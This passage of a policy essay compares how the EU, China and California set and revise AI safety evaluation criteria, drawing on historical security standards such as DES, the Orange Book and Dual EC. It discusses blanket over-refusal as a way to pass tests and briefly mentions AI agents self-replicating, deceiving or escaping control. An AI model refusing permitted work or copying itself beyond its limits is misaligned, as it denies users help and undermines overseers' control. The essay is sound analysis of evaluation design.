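The Commission can also clarify the Code without rewriting it. The Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains how to interpret one of the Code's commitments, which covers who within a company is responsible for managing systemic risk. It examines the commitment's wording, context and purpose, much as a court would, and ends with recommendations and a checklist. Such guidance is useful, but it can cause problems if it accumulates for years without being incorporated into a new edition, as happened with the Orange Book.

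The Commission's heavy dependence on what developers tell it is a harder problem. In November 2026 it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, including how many there had been and what the companies had changed in response. An open letter summarised by Uuk objects that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. Its signatories, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about evaluation results and computing power. They are right, because reproducible results are of little use if nobody outside the company tries to reproduce them. The Commission has the legal powers it needs to evaluate a model itself, require changes, take the model off the market and impose fines.

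### China fixes the method and changes the questions

China began with a technical document in February 2024, available in English as AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The national standard based on it, GB/T 45654-2025, came out about 14 months later, on 25 April 2025, and took effect that November. The standard is only recommended, as the letters GB/T indicate, but regulators use it when public AI services register with them, so developers have good reason to follow it.

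*Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a standard from the Standardization Administration of China, lists 31 risks, most of them kinds of content that a model shouldn't produce. To test for them, a company or an outside evaluator builds several collections of words and questions.

| Collection | Minimum size | Minimum updates | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords for finding forbidden content | 10,000 | Weekly | None |
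| Questions that may draw out unsafe answers | 2,000 | Monthly | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | Monthly | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | Monthly | Refuses at most 5% |

For the first pass mark, people check the model's answers to at least 1,000 questions from the bank, and software checks its answers to at least 1,000. The model has to reach 90% in both checks. For the other two pass marks, the evaluator draws at least 300 questions from each bank.

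The questions that a model should answer cover subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a developer can't pass simply by making its model refuse everything near a sensitive topic. Western developers could use a similar check, since a model that refuses every question about viruses would look very safe in a test of biological knowledge but couldn't help a doctor who needed to ask about them.

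A company also may not collect training data from a source if more than 5% of a sample is illegal or "unhealthy". People then check at least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be acceptable.

The 31 risks, the sizes of the question banks and the pass marks are frozen until the committee issues a new edition, but the questions can change every month without anyone's permission. The vocabulary can also change, because the standard refers to a separate list of security terms without naming an edition, so the latest one always applies. By contrast, NIST adopted only the 2012 edition of the ISO text in FIPS 140-3.

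This is a sensible way to deal with leaked and outdated questions, but the rule on updates is weak because it sets no minimum number of new questions. A company could add one a month and leave the other 1,999 unchanged. The standard also recommends using a bank of risky questions to improve a model and then retest it, but doesn't require the company to keep those questions out of the final assessment. A model could then pass because it had been trained on them.

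The single pass mark of 90% can also hide complete failure on particular risks. The bank must contain at least 50 questions on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks. In a bank of 2,000 questions, a risk with only 50 makes up 2.5% of the total. A model could give an unsafe answer to every question on four such risks and still score 90%, provided that the evaluator's sample had the same proportions and the model answered all the other questions safely. A separate pass mark for each risk would fix this, but measuring each one precisely would take a larger sample.

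It isn't clear how strictly companies must follow all these numbers. The 2024 document, as translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, includes the question banks in its main text. The 2025 standard puts them in an appendix marked "for reference", along with the limits on refusals, and keeps only the 90% mark in the main text. CSET's translators also doubt that the stricter measures are enforceable, given how fiercely Chinese AI companies compete and how often they release new models.

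Some of those companies, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei Cloud, helped to draft the standard. This must have made it more practical, but it also gave them a say in how hard the test would be. When a company makes an important update to its model, it has to repeat the assessment in-house. This avoids the long queues of FIPS 140, but it leaves the company to judge its own model.

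### What the 31 risks leave out

Eight of the risks concern politics or forbidden content, such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, promoting terrorism or spreading obscenity. Nine are forms of discrimination. Five are commercial, such as revealing trade secrets, and seven concern individual rights, such as privacy. The last two risks are inaccurate answers and unhelpful answers, which matter most in services such as medical advice.

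None of the 31 is about helping someone make a biological weapon, breaking into computer networks or escaping human control. A request for bomb-making instructions might well come under terrorism or illegal content. But the test counts unacceptable answers and doesn't measure what a model can do. A model that refuses every request to attack a power station may still be able to do it once somebody removes its safeguards. An AI agent could also copy itself to another computer without giving an unacceptable answer.

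The pass mark wouldn't suit these dangers either. It is unpleasant if 10% of a chatbot's answers to provocative questions are offensive, but nobody should release a chatbot if 10% of its answers to questions about pathogens are useful to a terrorist.

Chinese experts know about these risks. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from a group co-led by a Chinese researcher and one based in Britain, discusses loss of control, deception and self-replication. For dangers that would be widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before release, with thresholds set in advance. Baidu, Huawei and MiniMax contributed to the report, and they or their subsidiaries had helped draft the national standard. The report doesn't represent any government's position. China may deal with these risks through other rules, but a company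 can meet GB/T 45654 without testing for them.

China should write a separate standard for agents rather than add a 32nd risk to the list. Question banks are a poor way to test agents, which have to carry out long tasks with real tools. It could have its own test method and a much stricter threshold, and the committee could revise it without reopening the rules on content.

### California has developers write their own criteria

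California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks from their models. The framework must explain how the developer uses national and international standards and industry best practices. A developer could, for example, explain how it applies NIST's draft guide or ISO/IEC 42001. California doesn't have to amend the law when NIST revises its guide.

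A developer can change its framework at any time, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a significant change. The law therefore allows a developer to replace a saturated test immediately, but also to raise a threshold that its next model would otherwise exceed.

Publishing safety frameworks, as SB 53 requires, is an improvement on a management certificate. Two companies could set very different limits on the dangerous help their models may give and both hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Both could probably comply with SB 53 too, but outsiders could then compare the limits and criticise the laxer company, as long as the published frameworks were detailed enough to include those limits.

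According to *Trust but Verify*, a study by Ziosi and colleagues (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, California still has to decide how detailed the frameworks should be, which companies to cover and how to sort through reports of incidents. The study presents SB 53 as an answer to a dilemma. If legislators act too early, they may entrench rules that don't work, and if they wait, people may get hurt. The law is meant to produce evidence for better rules later. The law lets companies design their own safety practices, because they have most of the expertise, and gives public bodies the power to check what the companies claim.

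Judging by the study's recommendations, trust has worked better than verification so far. The study urges California to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models and to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. It also warns of systems that could fully automate AI research and so improve themselves. A framework written today may be a poor guide to that danger.

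One of the study's writers has since moved to Anthropic, another has moved to California's emergency services office, which receives incident reports under the law, and an adviser has moved to OpenAI. The study discloses these moves. All three people know the subject well, but they may be more inclined than most to think that companies and the state can make this arrangement work.

SB 53 also requires regular review of its own definitions in case they go out of date. It counts a developer as large if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million and it has trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations. The computing threshold is a rough proxy for danger, and it will become less accurate as developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing power. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and recommend changes. Only the legislature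 can make those changes, so a dangerous model trained with less computing power could fall outside the law for a year or more.

New York and Illinois have adopted rules similar to California's. If the three states come to define a large developer differently, companies will face some of the duplication that international standards are supposed to prevent. The extra work should be modest as long as a company can send the same framework to all three.

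### Who can change the criteria

| Approach | Who makes changes | Speed | Developers' position meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | CEN and CENELEC write the standards; the Commission decides whether they give a presumption | Over three years for the first standard | No high-risk duties until December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU, general-purpose models | The Code's drafters, with the Commission judging whether the result is adequate | Under a year for the first version | Duties already apply; developers can use the Code or another adequate method |
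| China | A national committee changes the method; evaluators change the questions | 14 months from technical document to standard; monthly for questions | Services stay available, with a new assessment after important updates |
| California | Each developer changes its own framework; the legislature changes the definitions | Immediately for frameworks; yearly reviews for definitions | Developers must follow their current framework |

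The criteria change fastest where developers control them. This helps when a test has become useless, but it also means that the fastest revisions get the least independent scrutiny. By contrast, many people examine the EU's harmonised standards before they take effect, but companies went more than three years without any to follow.

A developer could keep control of its tests if somebody else checked the results, but few governments are equipped to check them. The World Internet Conference's experts compared 24 countries and found that most were better at setting up institutions than at evaluating models or verifying companies' claims. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting and sharing incidents. Even with quite different laws, California and the EU could both run short of testers, because they need the same small group of people who know how to test a frontier model.

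## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Governments writing AI criteria face many of the choices that security agencies have faced since the 1970s. The table compares the main cases. For ciphers and protocols, "criteria" means the design that products had to use.

| Case | Who wrote the criteria | Drafts and reasons public? | What made them binding | Review or end date kept? | Foreigners took part? | Outcome |
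|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DES, 1977 | IBM, with changes from the NSA | Text yes, reasons no | Federal standard | Reviews held, key never lengthened | No | A key that was too short stayed approved until 2005 |
| Orange Book, 1983 | A centre inside the NSA | Drafts yes | Defense Department rules | No new edition after 1985 | No | 76 evaluations, few in the higher classes |
| ITSEC and Common Criteria, 1991 and 1998 | European agencies, later with North American ones | Yes | Government purchasing rules | ITSEC gave way to the joint project when its review was due | Yes | Shared certificates, slow evaluations |
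| FIPS 140, 1994 to 2019 | NIST, later ISO and IEC | NIST's drafts yes, ISO's less so | US law | Review took 14 years; old certificates lapsed on time | Yes, through ISO | Over 5,000 validations, long queues |
| BS 7799, 1995 | A ministry, BSI and seven companies | ISO's members saw a finished text | Mostly customers' demands | Revised in 2005, 2013 and 2022 | Yes, once it reached ISO | Worldwide use, unknown effect on breaches |
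| SEED and certificate rules, from 1999 | South Korean agencies | Cipher yes | Banking rules | None set | No | Bank customers tied to one browser |
| AES, 2001, and post-quantum standards, 2024 | Competing teams, with NIST choosing | Yes | Federal encryption rules | Deadline for switching brought forward to 2030 | Yes | Weak candidates failed before anyone relied on them |
| WAPI, 2003 | A Chinese ministry's group | Cipher secret until 2006 | Planned sales ban, later phone approvals | None set | No | Rejected at ISO, still used in government offices |
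| Dual EC, 2005 | NSA | Origin of constants secret | Optional, but validation required the NSA's constants | None set | Yes, at ISO | Dropped six years after a public warning |
| Simon and Speck, proposed 2014 | NSA | Ciphers yes, reasons only in 2017 | Nothing | None set | Yes | One ISO/IEC committee refused them, another accepted them |
| China's GB/T 45654, 2025 | A national committee, with companies | Forerunner published in 2024 | Registration of AI services | Monthly changes to questions | No sign of it | In use, but omits dangerous capabilities |
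| California's SB 53, 2025 | Each developer | Frameworks yes | State law | First yearly review due in 2027 | Not applicable | Too early to tell |
| AI 800-2, 2026 | NIST | Draft yes, comments no | Nothing | No final version by December | Yes, in the version for the international network | Basis of joint guidance in six months |
| Classified hacking benchmark, 2026 | NSA and other US agencies | No | Officially nothing | Unknown | Apparently not | Unknown |
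| EU high-risk AI standards, 2026 | CEN and CENELEC | Hard for outsiders to follow | AI Act | Deadlines missed, duties postponed | Within Europe | One harmonised standard by October |

### Secret reasons and missed reviews

The designers of DES, Dual EC, Simon and Speck, and WAPI all kept something important secret, at least at first. Outside experts came to distrust all of these designs, although only Dual EC very probably contained a deliberate weakness. ISO's members approved Dual EC and later rejected WAPI, so their votes did not reliably identify sabotaged designs. But the members had little evidence to judge by while the designers withheld their reasons.

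Promises to review criteria achieved little. NIST reviewed DES three times without lengthening its key, and it began reviewing FIPS 140-2 on time but took 14 years to replace it. The end date for FIPS 140-2 certificates was more effective, because the certificates lapsed on the day NIST had announced. If an authority does nothing, criteria due for review stay in force, while criteria with a sunset date expire. But NIST could keep to its date because it had approved a replacement seven years earlier. The EU had almost no finished standards when its duties for high-risk AI systems were about to start, so legislators postponed those duties.

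International standards repeatedly borrowed from national ones, including ITSEC, BS 7799 and NIST's draft on AI testing, as the argument for acting first implied they would. The argument for waiting was partly right that early movers would duplicate tests and struggle to give up their own rules. Microsoft had the same version of Windows evaluated twice, and South Korea took about twenty years to remove its certificate rules. But NIST and the NSA quickly gave up the draft Federal Criteria because no business depended on them yet, whereas many businesses depended on the South Korean rules.

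### Acting before one knows enough

Paul David, an economic historian, argued in *Some new standards for the economics of standardization in the information age* (1987) that public authorities have the most influence over a technology when they know the least about it. Before many people have bought equipment, a government can steer the market with a small purchase or a simple rule. By the time it knows which design is best, most people may already own a different one.

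Nuclear power is an example. In the late 1950s there were about a dozen relevant kinds of reactor, none clearly superior. The US Navy chose light-water reactors for its submarines, and by the time a civilian market emerged, the industry was committed to them. Cabral and Kretschmer's *Standards battles and public policy* cites the economist Robin Cowan, who wrote in 1990 that the light-water design was considered inferior to others.

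David Collingridge had already described a broader version of this problem in *The social control of technology* (1980). Morozov (2012), in *The Collingridge Dilemma*, sums it up as a trade-off between knowing a technology's impact and being able to influence its course. Paul David suggested that governments try "to delay the market from committing", while Collingridge put more emphasis on making decisions that people could reverse or correct later.

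The Orange Book fits the dilemma well, but it supports Collingridge's advice better than David's, because many of its flaws became apparent only in use.

DES, Dual EC and the South Korean banking rules fit the dilemma less well, because in each case the authority had the knowledge while it could still act. Critics pointed out the short key in 1977, while DES was new. Microsoft's researchers explained the possible back door in Dual EC in 2007, when NIST could have withdrawn it easily. South Korean regulators could see in 2000 that foreign browsers had strong encryption. Hindsight makes the right decision look easier than it was, since most standards attract critics and some of them are wrong. Still, more research would not have solved the problem, which was that nobody had to answer a well-founded warning by a fixed date.

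Knowledge also doesn't always grow steadily with experience. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, notes that Collingridge stressed the order of events, while a later formulation by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters focused on uncertainty. The later formulation fits the case of the weaknesses that AI models found in 2026 in cryptography already in wide use.

### When waiting provides information

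Cabral and Kretschmer built a mathematical model of the timing question in which two standards compete and customers arrive one at a time. Each customer prefers one of the standards but also benefits from choosing what others already use. A policymaker knows that most customers prefer one standard but doesn't know which one, and can intervene only once.

A policymaker who cares only about present users should back the leading standard at once, if its lead is large, because that benefits the most people now. One who cares only about future users should wait until the market is about to settle on a winner, then help the standard that is behind. In the model, the optimal amount of help removes half of the leader's advantage. Waiting lets the policymaker learn from more customers' choices, and the help delays the market from settling a little longer, though the leader will probably still win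 if it is better.

Cabral and Kretschmer call their results tentative, and two of their assumptions matter for AI safety criteria. Their model assumes that information arrives as long as customers keep buying, but a government that waits for an international AI test learns something only if others are testing models in the meantime and publishing their findings. The model's patient policymaker also ignores present users, which a safety institute can't do if people may get hurt while it waits.

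The model is more useful for thinking about how long a decision will last. Cabral and Kretschmer expect policymakers to be less patient with technologies that will soon be obsolete, such as digital audio tape, than with colour television. By the same reasoning, it makes little sense to spend three years choosing test questions that will be useful for six months, but it makes sense to be more patient with definitions that will be used for twenty years.

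### Why people stay with an old standard

Economists have also studied why people keep using a standard after a better one appears. Farrell and Saloner (1985), in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, found that firms with identical preferences and complete information would not get stuck with the old standard. But firms that are unsure what the others want may all keep it, even though they would all gain from switching together.

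The same economists added existing users to the theory in *Installed Base and Compatibility* (1986). When people switch gradually, the first to move suffer most from being incompatible with everyone else, so people can switch too slowly ("excess inertia"). They can also switch too quickly ("excess momentum"), because those who switch don't bear the harm to the users they leave behind.

DES is a good example of inertia, because a bank that changed its cipher alone could no longer exchange encrypted messages with banks that hadn't. NIST eased this problem by having agencies buy Triple DES equipment that could also run ordinary DES. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) lists such converters as one way to make products compatible, along with negotiating in a standards body, following a leader, and letting each user choose separately. China's proposal to delete WEP from the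 international Wi-Fi standard carried the opposite risk, since it would have stranded the owners of existing devices.

The theory explains much less about evaluation criteria, because two computers can work together even if one has an Orange Book rating and the other an ITSEC certificate. The Orange Book's managers refused to revise it because they feared restarting an argument among government agencies. Manufacturers renewed ITSEC certificates because it was cheaper to have a product's new version evaluated under familiar criteria. In South Korea, a bank that wanted to drop the certificates first had to satisfy the regulators, whatever other banks were doing.

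Lock-in also comes in degrees. Greenstein (1994), in *Invisible Hands Versus Invisible Advisors*, complained that economic models treated lock-in as more permanent than it usually is, since people constantly update real standards. Under the Common Criteria, for example, the American scheme kept revising its operating system profile while still using the common catalogue.

### Leaving the newest questions to newer institutions

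Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, interviewed 50 experts on AI standards, including people who write them and people who use them. They focused on standards for fairness in large language models. The interviewees thought standards bodies such as ISO had a strong reputation and sound procedures, but doubted that these bodies could keep up with AI.

Some interviewees said that efforts to include more people had slowed the work further, because newcomers reopened questions that were nearly settled. Participation was still very unequal. One interviewee said that large technology companies pay experts to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five.

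Countries also disagree about what is fair. Under an American rule of thumb, a hiring process may be discriminatory if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the most favoured group's. One interviewee said that using a standard based on this rule would be illegal in Britain.

Roberts and Ziosi conclude that traditional standards bodies should handle "trailing-edge" (well-established) issues and focus on general procedures and management. AI safety institutes and industry groups should write the detailed specifications for "leading-edge" issues, such as how to test the newest models. The two would work together. For example, an ISO standard might set out the steps of an evaluation, and an industry group such as MLCommons would supply the benchmark.

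The older cases largely support this division. ISO did well with BS 7799 and AES, which had both been in use for years. CEN and CENELEC struggled when the European Commission asked for standards on unsettled matters. The interviews are weaker support for such a broad conclusion because they concern one issue, which Roberts and Ziosi say they did not choose to be representative. Newer institutions also aren't necessarily more open. The NSA can revise its hacking benchmark quickly, but outsiders can't check it.

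### When company practice becomes the standard

If standards bodies wait for agreement on a question, AI companies may settle it first. Several developers already have safety frameworks with thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A committee that starts work in 2028 might treat those thresholds as normal practice only because everyone is used to them.

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with international risk management standards. The frameworks were more specific about AI and easier to update, but they often didn't explain why the company had chosen a particular threshold, or how a test result related to the likelihood and severity of harm. The researchers want future standards to combine the strengths of both, and they welcome the move from in-house to more uniform practice.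 That move would be good if standards committees demanded the missing explanations, but if they merely copied the thresholds, a company's unexplained choice would look like expert consensus. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about rules in general, that copying existing ones keeps things simple but entrenches them further.

Basing criteria on company practice is a more serious worry for AI thresholds than it was for passwords and backups. BS 7799 also began as a description of what well-run companies did, but a company with poor security usually suffers when it is broken into, so it has some reason to adopt good practices. If an AI developer sets its threshold for biological risks too high, most of the victims will be people outside the company. Roberts and Ziosi likewise argue that companies readily write standards when their products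 have to work together, but have less incentive to write strict ones about harm to others.

ISO doesn't necessarily have to hurry, because a national institute can publish its own threshold and its reasons while the international bodies wait. A later committee would then have more than company documents to work from.

### How often to revise a test: an illustration

A simple calculation shows why one timetable won't suit every part of a set of criteria. The numbers are invented.

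Suppose a new test has 100 points of usefulness and loses *d* points for each month of its age. Revising it costs *c* point-months, where one point-month is the loss of one point for one month. If an authority revises the test every *T* months, the test is on average *T*/2 months old, so the average loss from ageing is *dT*/2 points. Spreading the cost of each revision over *T* months adds *c*/*T*. The total is

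*dT*/2 + *c*/*T*

This is smallest when the two parts are equal, which gives *T* = √(2*c*/*d*).

Let *c* be 40. A set of hacking tasks that loses 5 points a month needs revising every √(80/5) = 4 months. A testing method that loses 0.2 points a month needs revising every √(80/0.2) = 20 months. If the authority revised both every 20 months, the average total loss for the hacking tasks would rise from 20 points to 52. If it revised both every 4 months, the average total loss for the testing method would rise from 4 points to 10.4.

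The interval doesn't have to be exact. Revising the hacking tasks every 8 months instead of every 4 raises the loss only from 20 points to 25. The work of reaching agreement matters more. If many countries had to approve each change, and a revision therefore took 25 times as much work, the best interval for the hacking tasks would be 20 months, by which time they would have lost all 100 points.

The formula assumes that tests lose usefulness at a steady rate, although a leak can make one useless immediately. It also assumes that revisions are instantaneous and always succeed. It leaves out what people learn from using a test, and the possibility that developers who know the timetable will release a model just before a harder version is introduced. There is no agreed way to measure usefulness in points, or to compare the loss of a point with the harm from a dangerous model that passes.

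### How far the comparison holds

The evidence is narrower than fifteen cases would suggest. The NSA or NIST wrote, chose or altered the criteria in nine of them, so many of the same habits and rivalries recur. The cases are also well known, often because the standards caused a scandal or spread around the world. Historians are less likely to study a useful standard that was quietly revised for decades. Several of the best accounts come from participants who had reputations to defend.

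We also don't know what would have happened under different choices. A new edition of the Orange Book in 1987 might have attracted more manufacturers, or manufacturers might have complained about changing requirements. South Korean banks might have dropped their plug-ins sooner under looser rules, or might have kept them to avoid liability. We can use the table to suggest explanations, but not to measure how much difference any one choice made.

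Faveri and colleagues studied nanotechnology, European environmental data, telecommunications and the internet, and one of their four lessons is to establish standards for definitions and measurement early. This lends a little support to the lesson from the Common Criteria, though theirs is also a small set of selected cases.

AI tests also differ from ciphers and network protocols in needing little technical compatibility. Unlike two phones, which must use the same protocol to connect, two hospitals can use models that passed different tests. Roberts and Ziosi likewise distinguish AI from a railway gauge. Using the same test makes scores comparable, but an institute can run an old test and a new one side by side for a while. Lock-in would therefore come mainly from laws that name a particular test and purchasing rules that require it.

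In some industries, a few dominant private buyers can make every supplier get the same certificate. Roberts and Ziosi think this is harder with AI because so many different sectors use the same models. Governments may therefore have more influence than any private customer, provided their purchasing officers enforce the requirements, which they often failed to do with the Orange Book.

Some mistakes with AI will also be harder to reverse, even after the standard that allowed them is corrected. When NIST withdrew Dual EC, users could switch to another random number generator and replace their keys. If a government sets a threshold too high and a developer publishes a dangerous model's weights, the government can lower the threshold, but it can't recall the copies people have already downloaded.
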